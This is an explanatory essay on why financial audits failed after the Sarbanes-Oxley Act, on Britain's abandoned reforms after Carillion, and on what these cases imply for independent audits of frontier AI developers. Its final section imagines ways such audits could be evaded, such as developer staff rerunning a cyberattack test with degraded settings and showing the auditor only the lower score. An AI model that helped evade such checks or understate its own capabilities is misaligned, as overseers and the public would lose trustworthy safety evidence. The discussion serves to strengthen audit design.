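# Audit failures after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the limits of audit reform

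## What an audit promises and what the 2002 reforms changed

A statutory audit is a legally required yearly check of a company's accounts by an outside firm. A company's managers are responsible for its accounts and have reason to make the results look good. Shareholders and lenders cannot inspect the books themselves, so they rely on an auditor to do it. In the United States, the requirement dates from the Depression. *The Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy D* (Wiggins, Bennett and Metrick, 2019) recounts that in 1933 the New York Stock Exchange began to require audited accounts from companies seeking a listing, and that the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required audits for companies that sell securities to the public.

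Congress overhauled this system in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, and other countries tightened their own rules. Large companies still failed soon after auditors had approved their accounts. Ernst & Young (EY) audited the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt in 2008, and the German payments company Wirecard, which became insolvent in 2020. KPMG audited Carillion, a British construction and services company that collapsed in 2018. An audit can fail because of its rules, its evidence, the auditor's judgement or the regulator's oversight, and a reform that fixes one of these may leave the others unchanged.

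### How an audit works

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, writes the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard on the auditor's general duties, *AS 1000*, management is responsible for preparing the accounts and the auditor for giving an opinion on them. British and German auditors follow international standards that define the main terms in much the same way.

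The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* sets out the steps of an audit in order. A firm first decides whether to accept or keep a client, and considers whether the managers have integrity. It then plans the audit and looks for the places where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. The team discusses how someone could falsify the accounts, questions managers and directors, and checks revenue for odd patterns.

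Next, the auditor tests the company's records. A large company records millions of transactions, so the auditor checks samples, comparing invoices with delivery notes, ledger entries with bank statements, and recorded stock with a count in the warehouse. Some figures, such as the expected final profit on a building contract, are estimates that no document can confirm, so the auditor has to examine management's assumptions and look for bias in them. Finally, the auditor weighs all the evidence, including any that contradicts management, and issues an opinion.

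That opinion offers reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* uses the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the total mix of information. Materiality therefore depends on the circumstances of an error as well as its size. A $1 million error matters little at a company that earns $5 billion, unless, for example, it hides a payment to the chief executive.

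An auditor who has enough evidence that the accounts present the company fairly gives an unqualified opinion, which carries no reservations. Otherwise the auditor must state reservations, decline to give an opinion or resign. Almost all large companies receive unqualified opinions, and investors learn little from one except that the auditor had no reservations.

Professional scepticism is an auditor's duty to question what management says and to look for evidence against it. Under AS 1000, auditors should assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and should watch for bias in themselves as well as in the client.

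External confirmation is evidence that an auditor gets directly from an outside party, such as a bank stating a balance. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses the balance to check and corresponds with the bank directly, because anyone else who handles a letter could alter it. A reply that is unsigned or comes from an unexpected address is a warning sign. If the bank sends its answer to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask the bank to send it again. For financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, US auditors must either confirm cash that third parties hold or look at the holder's own records, which the older American standard did not require.

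### What an auditor owes on fraud

Auditors must plan their work to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from fraud or error, although auditors have sometimes described fraud as outside their job. Federal law also requires every audit to include procedures designed to detect illegal acts that directly and materially affect the accounts, as explained in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Because managers can override the controls they run, the auditor must also examine journal entries, review estimates for bias and ask whether large, unusual transactions have a real business purpose. Some tests should be unpredictable, so that the client cannot prepare for them.

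Audits still have wide limits. According to the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, auditors do not determine whether fraud has legally occurred, rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as forgery experts. If an outside party colludes with management and sends a false confirmation, a properly conducted audit may miss the fraud. An undetected fraud therefore does not prove that the audit was bad. Investigators have to ask what evidence the auditor had and what evidence the standards required the auditor to get.

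### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the Act

Enron had moved debts into partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, gave it unqualified opinions year after year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen staff had shredded documents as the SEC began to ask questions, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer, and little of the firm was left when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Also in June 2002, another Andersen client, the telecoms company WorldCom, disclosed a multibillion-dollar accounting fraud. Congress passed the Act the following month.

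Until then the American profession had largely regulated itself, and a committee of its own institute wrote the auditing standards. The Act gave that job to the PCAOB. *Financial Assurance* (2024), from NTIA, the US telecommunications policy agency, describes the board as a non-profit corporation under the SEC, which approves its rules and budget. The PCAOB also registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. It publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, without naming the clients. According to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin*, criticism of a firm's quality control stays secret if the firm deals with it satisfactorily within 12 months.

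Other provisions dealt with the ties between auditor and client. Section 201 bars a firm from selling certain services to companies it audits, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems and internal audit. The firm may still give tax advice if the audit committee, the directors who oversee financial reporting, approves it beforehand. Under section 203, the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave the client after five years, although the firm may stay for decades. Section 301 requires listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors and gives it the power to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. Before the Act, managers had often chosen the auditor themselves.

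The Act also put duties on the company. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify each annual and quarterly report, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal controls every year. These are routine checks against errors and theft, such as a second signature on large payments. At larger companies, the auditor must also give a separate opinion on the controls. PwC's *In-Depth Guide to Public Company Auditing* calls this combination an integrated audit, because the same firm examines the controls and the accounts together.

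### What the Act left in place

The audited company still pays the auditor. Lehman paid EY $150 million between 2001 and 2008, and the new law was in force for all but the first year or so of that period. Wiggins and colleagues point out that a big bank may be an audit partner's only client, so a partner who challenges its managers risks their own career. Section 301 weakens this pressure by having the directors on the audit committee hire the auditor. But those directors sit on the audited company's board, and they usually hear about the auditor's work from the managers who deal with the auditor every day.

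Management also still produces most of the evidence, including contracts, ledgers, forecasts and explanations. Auditors can get outside confirmation only for items a third party can vouch for.

A few firms still audit most large companies. Andersen's collapse reduced the five biggest firms to the "Big Four": Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. A US government study that Wiggins and colleagues cite found that these firms collected 94.4% of public companies' audit fees in 2006. An advisory committee to the US Treasury warned in 2008 that losing another of them would be a risk to the financial system. Regulators have a weaker threat against a firm whose collapse they need to avoid. A multinational company that is unhappy with its auditor has at most three others of the same size to choose from, and some of them may already be selling it consulting.

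### Evidence on whether audits improved

A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is the most visible sign that an audit missed something. The PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025) found that from 2005 to 2024, about 3% of companies a year had a serious restatement, meaning that investors could no longer rely on the earlier accounts. The series starts after the Act, so it cannot be used to compare rates before and after the reforms.

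Restatements are also an ambiguous measure of audit quality. About 29% of the companies with serious restatements had changed auditor in the previous year, against 11% of companies generally, which suggests that a new firm often finds what the old one missed. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality* reports that Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB until July 2025, said a poor audit may miss errors, and a careless auditor may happen to have a client whose accounts are right. Section 404 reports have not given much early warning either. Mayer Brown's *CAQ Report on Financial Statement Restatement Trends*, a law firm's summary of an industry study of 2013 to 2022, notes that companies generally reported weak controls only after announcing a restatement.

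Studies with a comparison group can better isolate the Act's effect. Section 404 at first applied only to companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares. Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compared companies near that threshold and found that those under the rule reported profits more cautiously, but also paid higher audit fees and lost market value. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that kept PCAOB inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in controls. Both results favour the reforms, but they concern everyday audit quality, and neither study's design could detect a change in how often frauds on Enron's scale occur.

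The PCAOB's own inspections give the most recent figures. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion when signing it. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the results for 780 audits at 143 firms:

| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
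| Big Four, US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All firms | 38% | 23% |

A deficiency does not mean the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's trade body, reports that only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025 led to a restatement. Inspectors also choose audits largely by risk (Flook, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, 2026), so the deficiency rates do not describe audits in general.

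In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, doubts that the fall in 2025 is real. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. He calculates that the rate for the Big Four together would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier trend had continued, but it was 8%. Over the same period, the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but he admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

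The table does not settle what caused the improvement. Smaller American firms also improved sharply, which lobbying by the Big Four would not explain, although a general softening of inspections might. Yet the same regulator found slightly more faults at the networks' foreign members, which a general softening would not easily explain. Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman, said in October 2026 that the board was still working to identify the causes. Until it does, the 8% is weak evidence of better auditing. It is even weaker evidence about the 2002 Act, because the Act's main provisions stayed the same while the Big Four's rate more than doubled from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*.

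### What famous failures can show

These statistics are needed because the scandals alone cannot show whether the Act worked. Nobody sees the failures a reform prevents. If a law cut the number of disastrous audits from ten in a decade to four, the public would read about the four and might conclude that the law had done nothing. A manager who gave up a plan to inflate profits because the auditor was going to write to the bank leaves no record to count. Lehman's collapse after Congress passed the Act is therefore not enough to show that the Act failed. A quiet decade would not show that it succeeded either, since there may be frauds that no one has found yet. A single case can show whether the law provided a safeguard and how it gave way, but not how often the safeguards work.

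The cases also fell under different laws. Lehman was subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, including PCAOB oversight, executive certification and section 404, when it published its last accounts, but Carillion and Wirecard were not. KPMG audited Carillion under British law and the EU rules that then applied in Britain, with the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) as regulator. An EU directive of 2006 required public oversight of auditors in every member state and, at listed companies, audit committees and a change of lead partner at least every seven years. A second round of EU reform in 2014, which took effect in 2016, went further than the American Act by requiring listed companies to change their audit firm, normally after ten years, with extensions possible. It also capped the fees that the firm could earn from them for other permitted work.

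## Carillion and the British attempt to reform audit

Carillion built hospitals and roads and ran services for public bodies. KPMG gave its 2016 accounts an unqualified opinion on March 1, 2017. On July 10 the company announced it was setting aside £845 million for expected losses on its contracts. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2026), which censured Carillion for misleading investors, this effectively wiped out six years of profits. The shares fell 70% within three days, and Carillion went into liquidation on January 15, 2018. Its collapse led to three official reviews of British auditing and a long-promised bill, which the government abandoned in January 2026.

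### How estimates produced a profit

A hospital takes years to build, and a construction company cannot wait until the end to report whether it is making money. Under IAS 11, the accounting standard then in force, companies reported part of a project's expected profit each year as the work advanced. Carillion measured progress by cost, so when it had spent half of what it expected a project to cost, it recorded half of the expected revenue.

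Suppose a customer will pay £100 million for a building that should cost £90 million. Once the builder has spent £45 million, it records £50 million of revenue and a profit of £5 million. If it then raises its estimate of the total cost to £110 million, it expects a loss of £10 million and must report all of it at once. But the builder may argue that the customer owes another £20 million for delays and design changes. Adding that claim to the expected revenue turns the loss into an expected profit of £10 million, and the builder can report about £4 million of it immediately, even though the customer has not paid the claim and may never agree to.

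Carillion's policy was to count a disputed claim only when it was reasonably certain that the client would accept it. But the FCA found that senior executives set the UK construction division profit targets that its projects could no longer meet. To close the gap, the division used "management adjustments" to raise the project teams' figures without identifying which claims or savings would produce the money. These adjustments totalled about £245 million by the end of 2016. In December 2016, the project team at the Royal Liverpool University Hospital expected a loss of £21 million, while the company forecast a profit of £13.6 million.

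The division's managers warned the chief executive and the finance director about "hard risks", meaning forecast amounts that they thought the company was unlikely to recover. The total rose from about £172 million in autumn 2016 to £310 million in April 2017. The executives did not pass these warnings to the board or its audit committee, which received much more optimistic reports. The FCA fined the former chief executive, Richard Howson, £237,700 and a former finance director, Richard Adam, £232,800. Both men dropped their appeals in early 2026, so no court has tested the FCA's findings.

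Carillion had reported profits that its customers had not paid, and it relied on an "early payment facility" to pay its suppliers. Banks paid suppliers' invoices early and Carillion repaid the banks later. By the end of 2016, the facility covered £472 million of invoices. It worked much like a loan, but Carillion left it out of its reported borrowing and did not disclose its scale. The FRC's *Summary of Findings in Decision 1* adds that large movements in borrowing around the year end strongly suggested manipulation, for example by delaying payments to creditors.

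### What KPMG did with the evidence

KPMG had audited Carillion since the company's creation in 1999. The EU's new limit on how long a firm could audit the same company had a long transition period and had not yet required Carillion to change auditors. The FRC opened an investigation days after the collapse and announced its findings in October 2023.

KPMG's most damaging failing was in auditing the contract forecasts. During the 2016 audit, it identified more than £600 million of risky amounts on Carillion's contracts, but accepted provisions of £50.1 million for losses as reasonable. Many of the cost forecasts lacked supporting evidence and did not fit the contracts' track records, yet KPMG did not effectively challenge them. KPMG already had evidence of the risk, so the executives' silence towards the board cannot explain the failure.

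KPMG also did very little work on the early payment facility in each year from 2014 to 2016, and never clearly understood how it affected borrowing. The audit team did not respond adequately when KPMG's pension specialists warned that Carillion's assumptions were at the "extreme weak limit" and that moving some of them to the middle of the normal range would add at least £200 million to the pension liability.

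The FRC found that Peter Meehan, the KPMG partner in charge of the audit, sometimes told staff to record that he had reviewed their work without making sure that he had. Staff finished some audit tests more than six weeks after the date of the audit report but recorded them as done before it. KPMG had therefore given its opinion before it had all the supporting evidence.

Auditing standards already required evidence and professional scepticism, so Carillion's audit failed mainly through the auditor's judgement. The audit team repeatedly accepted figures that suited Carillion's management. One likely reason, given in the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023), is that Carillion was a very important client for both the firm and key members of the team. The FRC found no dishonesty in the audits themselves and judged that most of the breaches were not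 deliberate or reckless.

The FRC fined KPMG £26.5 million for the audits of 2014 to 2016, its largest fine at the time. It added £3.5 million for the 2013 audit, in which KPMG had accepted, without enough evidence, that several linked outsourcing deals were independent of one another. That treatment had significantly raised Carillion's profit. The FRC cut the total of £30 million to £21 million because KPMG cooperated and admitted the breaches. Meehan paid £350,000 after a similar discount, and his professional body excluded him for ten years. The case took more than five and a half years.

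### How KPMG staff misled the inspectors

A separate case concerned KPMG staff misleading the regulator. The FRC regularly inspects a selection of audits, and it chose KPMG's 2016 audit of Carillion for inspection. Staff gave the inspectors meeting minutes and a paper on how the team had selected contracts for testing, and said that both dated from the audit, although they had created them later. Staff had also misled inspectors about KPMG's 2014 audit of another company, Regenersis.

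The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022) reports that an independent tribunal found misconduct in the inspections of both audits. The tribunal fined KPMG £20 million, reduced to £14.4 million, and excluded four people from their professional body for between seven and ten years. A fifth, who had created false minutes on a colleague's instructions, received a severe reprimand. The tribunal did not consider whether the audits themselves were adequate.

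KPMG itself reported the misconduct to the FRC, which counted in its favour. The case also exposes a weakness in inspection, because inspectors judge an audit largely from the auditor's file and may not be able to tell a record made during the audit from one made for the inspection.

### What the three reviews proposed

Sir John Kingman, chairman of the insurer Legal & General, led the review of the FRC. His *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018), published by BEIS, then the business department, called the regulator a "ramshackle house". Unlike other major British regulators, the FRC had no proper basis in law. It depended partly on voluntary payments from companies, which could make it reluctant to offend them. Government policy also required it to delegate as much as possible to the accountants' professional bodies, so the largest audit firms were in effect regulated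 by their own trade association.

Kingman proposed to replace the FRC with the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority (ARGA), which would have powers set by Parliament and be funded by a compulsory levy. It would regulate the big audit firms directly and could order a company to correct its accounts without going to court. He also wanted a way to penalise all directors responsible for false accounts, including those who were not accountants. Auditors would have to alert the regulator to concerns about a company's survival.

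In a separate letter for the Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council (2018), Kingman considered whether a regulator should appoint companies' auditors and set their fees. The argument was that a company is a poor judge of how tough its own auditor should be. He thought this argument had force, but investors, whom the change was meant to help, firmly opposed the change, and no country had tried it. He instead suggested that the regulator could appoint an auditor only if there had been quality problems with the company's audit, if the company had parted with its auditor outside the normal rotation, or if a meaningful share of shareholders, even well under half, had voted against an appointment.

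After studying the dominance of the Big Four, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended closer regulation of audit committees and a separation between each firm's audit and consulting businesses. It also wanted most of the 350 largest listed companies to have two auditors, at least one of them from outside the Big Four. Tyrie (2019), in *CMA's final report for statutory audit market study*, argued that these joint audits would help smaller firms grow and give companies more choice. Critics doubted that two auditors would do better work than one. The CMA's *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) accepts that audits cannot be expected to prevent companies from failing.

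Sir Donald Brydon, a former chairman of the London Stock Exchange Group, reviewed the purpose of audit. In *Assess, Assure and Inform*, Brydon (2019) wrote that audit was "not broken but it has lost its way". He wanted auditors to go beyond confirming what directors had written and to tell readers what they had found. Auditors would have to make every reasonable effort to detect material fraud, and directors would report each year on what they had done to prevent it. A new resilience statement would cover the company's ability to survive in the short, medium and long term, and include tests of how it would cope if things went badly. Brydon was startled to find many of the same complaints about auditing in a report from 1992.

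The proposals correspond to Carillion's problems as follows:

| What went wrong at Carillion | Proposal that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Executives kept warnings of losses from the board | The chief executive and finance chief would sign a statement on internal controls (Brydon) |
| Bank-funded payments to suppliers hid the company's borrowing | Resilience statement, and audited reporting on payments to suppliers (Brydon) |
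| KPMG accepted management's forecasts | Joint audits (CMA), and disclosure of how far estimates could differ (Brydon) |
| KPMG did not respond to signs that the company might fail | Duty to alert the regulator (BEIS) |
| KPMG valued Carillion highly as a client | Separate audit businesses (CMA), and a limited power for the regulator to appoint auditors (Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council) |
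| The regulator had weak powers over firms and directors | ARGA (BEIS) |

None of the main proposals would have stopped a partner from recording reviews he had not done, or staff from creating documents for inspectors. The rules already forbade both, but breaches were hard to detect. The reform reviews also proposed no changes to the accounting rules for contract profits, which Brydon's terms of reference excluded. International standards now address part of this problem. IFRS 15, which replaced IAS 11 in 2018, sets a stricter test for counting disputed revenue, and since 2024 companies have had to disclose arrangements like Carillion's early payment facility. However, the profit reported during a long contract still depends on a forecast of its final cost.

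### The retreat from legislation

The government's March 2021 white paper took up much of what all three reviews had recommended. The government had already replaced the CMA's plan for joint audits with weaker "managed shared audits", in which a smaller firm would audit only part of a large group. In May 2022 ministers confirmed that they would create ARGA and extend the strictest rules to private companies with at least 750 employees and £750 million in annual turnover. They also decided to leave directors' statements on internal controls to the UK Corporate Governance Code, which lets a company depart from a provision if it explains why.

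In October 2023, days after the FRC announced KPMG's fines, the government withdrew regulations that would have required the largest companies to publish resilience and fraud statements, saying it wanted to reduce the burden on business. The new Labour government promised a draft audit bill in July 2024, but a year later it told Parliament the draft would not appear in that session. Germany, by comparison, passed a law on audit and financial supervision within about a year of Wirecard's insolvency.

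The British government dropped the bill on January 19, 2026, when McDougall (2026), the minister responsible, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that it would not even consult on the reforms. His department announced the decision the next day. McDougall's first reason was that the government's priority was economic growth and less administration, and some of the reforms would raise companies' costs. His second was that audits and their regulation had improved considerably since Carillion, which made major reform less urgent. His third was that Parliament was short of time. He accepted that the planned reforms "would be beneficial", and he still intended to put the FRC on a proper statutory footing when parliamentary time allowed.

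The accountancy profession did not welcome the bill's end, even though the bill would have regulated its members more strictly. In *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* (2026), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), the institute's chief executive, Alan Vallance, said he was disappointed. He agreed with the minister that auditing was much better than in 2018 but said the FRC still lacked some of the tools it needed. A week before the announcement, the FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, had urged the government to act before another scandal, according to Board Agenda's *Ditching audit reform risks UK reputation* (2026).

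Better audits are a reasonable argument for dropping some of the proposals, such as joint audits, but a weaker one for dropping the rest of the bill, which was also meant to hold directors to account for their companies' reports. At Carillion, the executives misrepresented the company's finances, and a better auditor could only have caught this afterwards. The FCA eventually fined the executives, but under market abuse and listing rules that do not cover large private companies.

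### Reforms tried and reforms never enacted

Some changes did not need a new law. In 2019 the government planned to carry out 48 of Kingman's 83 recommendations before any legislation, The Accountant reported. The FRC tightened its limits on the non-audit services that auditors can sell to their clients, and in 2021 it clarified auditors' duty to look for fraud. The Big Four agreed to run their audit practices separately from their consulting businesses by 2024. Since December 2022 the FRC has registered the firms that audit listed companies, banks and insurers, and it can impose conditions on those firms.

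The best evidence on these changes comes from inspections. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) gives the share of inspected audits that were good or needed only limited improvement:

| Inspection year | Six largest firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 74% | 22% |
| 2022/23 | 76% | 38% |
| 2023/24 | 74% | 21% |
| 2024/25 | 86% | 38% |
| 2025/26 | 83% | 46% |

In 2025/26 the FRC inspected 116 audits, and 79% met this standard, the same share as the year before. Three needed significant improvement, down from ten. Each of the Big Four reached at least 89% for the second year running, but BDO, another of the six largest firms, reached only 50%. At the other firms, six of the 13 audits inspected met the standard, and with so few audits, the rise in that share means little by itself.

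These results support the minister's claim that large firms' audits have improved, although they cannot show which change was responsible. In 2025/26 the FRC added some lower-risk audits at the largest firms to its inspections, but it found no significant difference in quality between these and the riskier ones, so adding them probably did not inflate the results much. Inspectors still found faults in areas where auditors must use judgement and challenge management firmly, including revenue and provisions, the same areas in which KPMG failed at Carillion. The weak results outside the Big Four suggest that compulsory joint audits might have lowered quality at first, even if smaller firms improved with experience.

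The reforms Britain tried have therefore raised the usual standard of audits at the biggest firms, but audit quality still varies across the market. Directors' statements on internal controls are too new to judge, because the code's new provision applies only to financial years that began in 2026 or later.

In July, the FRC (2026) also announced that it had revised its enforcement procedure so that it can engage with firms earlier and resolve cases faster. This could shorten cases like KPMG's, but it does not give the FRC new powers over directors, which would need an act of Parliament.

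Other reforms never took effect. Parliament did not create ARGA, require joint or shared audits, or give a regulator the power to appoint auditors. Large companies do not have to publish the resilience and fraud statements that Brydon proposed. Nobody has tried these ideas in Britain, so a future collapse would not show that they had failed. Current inspection results also cannot show that they are unnecessary.

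The FRC still lacked a proper statutory footing in July 2026, when the Business and Trade Committee questioned Dame Jayne-Anne Gadhia, the government's choice to chair it. The committee considered her competent and said she understood the trade-offs between the FRC's political independence and its accountability to ministers and Parliament. But according to Beyond the Vote's *Pre-appointment hearing with the Government's preferred candidate* (2026), she declined at that stage to say which powers the FRC needed to prevent another Carillion, or to make the case for giving it a statutory footing.

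## What the failures imply for independent audits of AI developers

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body examines an AI developer's systems, safety practices or claims. Most such work is still voluntary. Developers invite a few specialist groups to test a model under private contracts, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers rarely get more than a few weeks. An Illinois law requires the largest developers to be audited yearly from 2028. These developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits.

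### What Illinois will require

The governor of Illinois signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits. California and New York have similar safety laws, but neither requires independent audits, according to another firm's briefing, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Union has a code of practice whose signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate their models if they can find any. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

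The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Each developer must publish a safety framework with its rules for testing its models and limiting catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The developer decides which capabilities are dangerous and what to do about them. It must then follow its own rules, and the auditor checks whether it did.

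The developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of advanced models. But the act sets no limit on how long an auditor can keep the same client, and it creates no body like the PCAOB to inspect auditors' work.

Auditors will get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make auditors read the documents on its premises and restrict the notes and copies they make. The act does not say whether "materials" includes the model, so an auditor who wants to run tests may have to argue for access.

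The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also explain the audit's methods and what kind of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, but it may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. State officials also receive the redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

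### Four levels of assurance

A company audit aims at a single standard, reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", so that readers can tell how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main evidence | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The auditor's own tests of several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews and the developer's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
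| 2: moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's inner workings, reruns of some of the developer's tests, samples of logs, decision records, wider interviews | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data, continuous monitoring, records of computing use, authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
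| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent audit teams, tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 only the first level was in use. In one early example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

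Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out or promote AI assessments, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. They still acknowledge that audits at the two lower levels may find mistakes but are unlikely to detect fraud. Illinois does not specify a level of audit, and its maximum penalty for a first missed audit is no higher than the estimated cost of a level 2 audit.

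### One AI audit and three ways to fail

Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on their clients. The more detailed parallels below, including those with Lehman and Carillion, are inferences from the company cases, not findings about AI audits.

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires it to test every new model on 100 simulated cyberattacks before release. If the model completes more than 20, the developer must add strong filters against misuse and have outside experts try to break them. Each January, an auditor checks whether the developer followed these rules in the previous year.

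Wiggins and colleagues describe how Lehman, just before the end of a quarter, exchanged securities for cash under agreements to buy them back soon afterwards. These deals worked as short-term loans, but Lehman recorded them as sales, so its balance sheet looked smaller on the date it had to report. A test of an AI model can likewise show compliance only on the test date. The AI developer tests its model in March, gets a score of 18 and releases it with light filters. In April it connects the model to new software tools and lets it work longer on each task. The model could now complete 35 of the attacks, but the framework requires a test only for a new model, and this one doesn't count as new. The auditor finds that the developer ran the March test properly and reports that it complied.

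Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusion should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change materially. Automated monitoring would alert the auditor to the new tools in April, but someone would still have to decide whether the change was material, and the field has no agreed test for that. The auditor also needs an outside standard, because an auditor who checked only against the developer's own framework would find no breach. Lehman had to work within accounting rules that others had written, whereas an AI developer writes many of its own rules and could leave such a gap unintentionally.

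Wirecard's accounts included large sums of cash that did not exist, and EY approved them after relying on false bank records. An auditor of an AI developer could make a similar mistake by relying on the developer's records. Suppose an AI model completes 27 attacks on its first test. Staff repeat the test with settings that make the model perform worse until it completes only 18, then give the auditor only the last log. An auditor who only reads that log would pass the model.

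At level 2 the auditor would rerun a sample of the developer's tests and add others that the developer had not seen. The auditor would also compare statistical patterns in the outputs to confirm that customers were using the same model. These checks would probably expose the false score. But new tests cannot show whether the filters were working last June, whether managers approved the release before they saw the results, or whether the developer has a model it never mentioned.

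To find hidden models, an auditor needs a reliable account of the developer's computing use, which is part of level 3. If the developer rents chips from a cloud company, that company could tell the auditor directly how much computing the developer used, much as a bank confirms a balance in an external confirmation. A developer that runs its own data centres has no such outside party, so the auditor would have to rely on records that the developer controls or on checks of the hardware.

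**Accepting a client's optimism at Carillion.** KPMG accepted Carillion's optimistic contract forecasts although it had identified the risks. In the AI case, the model completes 24 attacks. The developer's staff argue that six of them should not count because they exploit outdated software, which reduces the score to 18. The auditor thinks four of the six should count, which would put the score at 22 and require the stronger filters. But the developer is the auditor's largest client and controls its access to the next model, so the auditor records the staff's judgement as reasonable.

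The Illinois ban on fees that depend on results would not remove this pressure, since the auditor could still lose next year's contract. A stronger safeguard is to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money could come from insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy. Other professions often consider a firm too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees, but AI auditors may struggle to stay below that because there are so few leading developers.

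The Illinois General Assembly also required large developers to let safety staff report serious dangers anonymously, and to share these reports with officers and directors every quarter. That could help if executives keep bad news from the board, as Carillion's did. But neither safeguard specifies which simulated attacks an auditor should count. Without an agreed standard, an independent auditor might accept the same six exclusions, especially if experts inside and outside the company make the same assumptions.

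### An experiment with independent pay

After the reforms of company auditing, audited companies still paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They knew of no enacted reform, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

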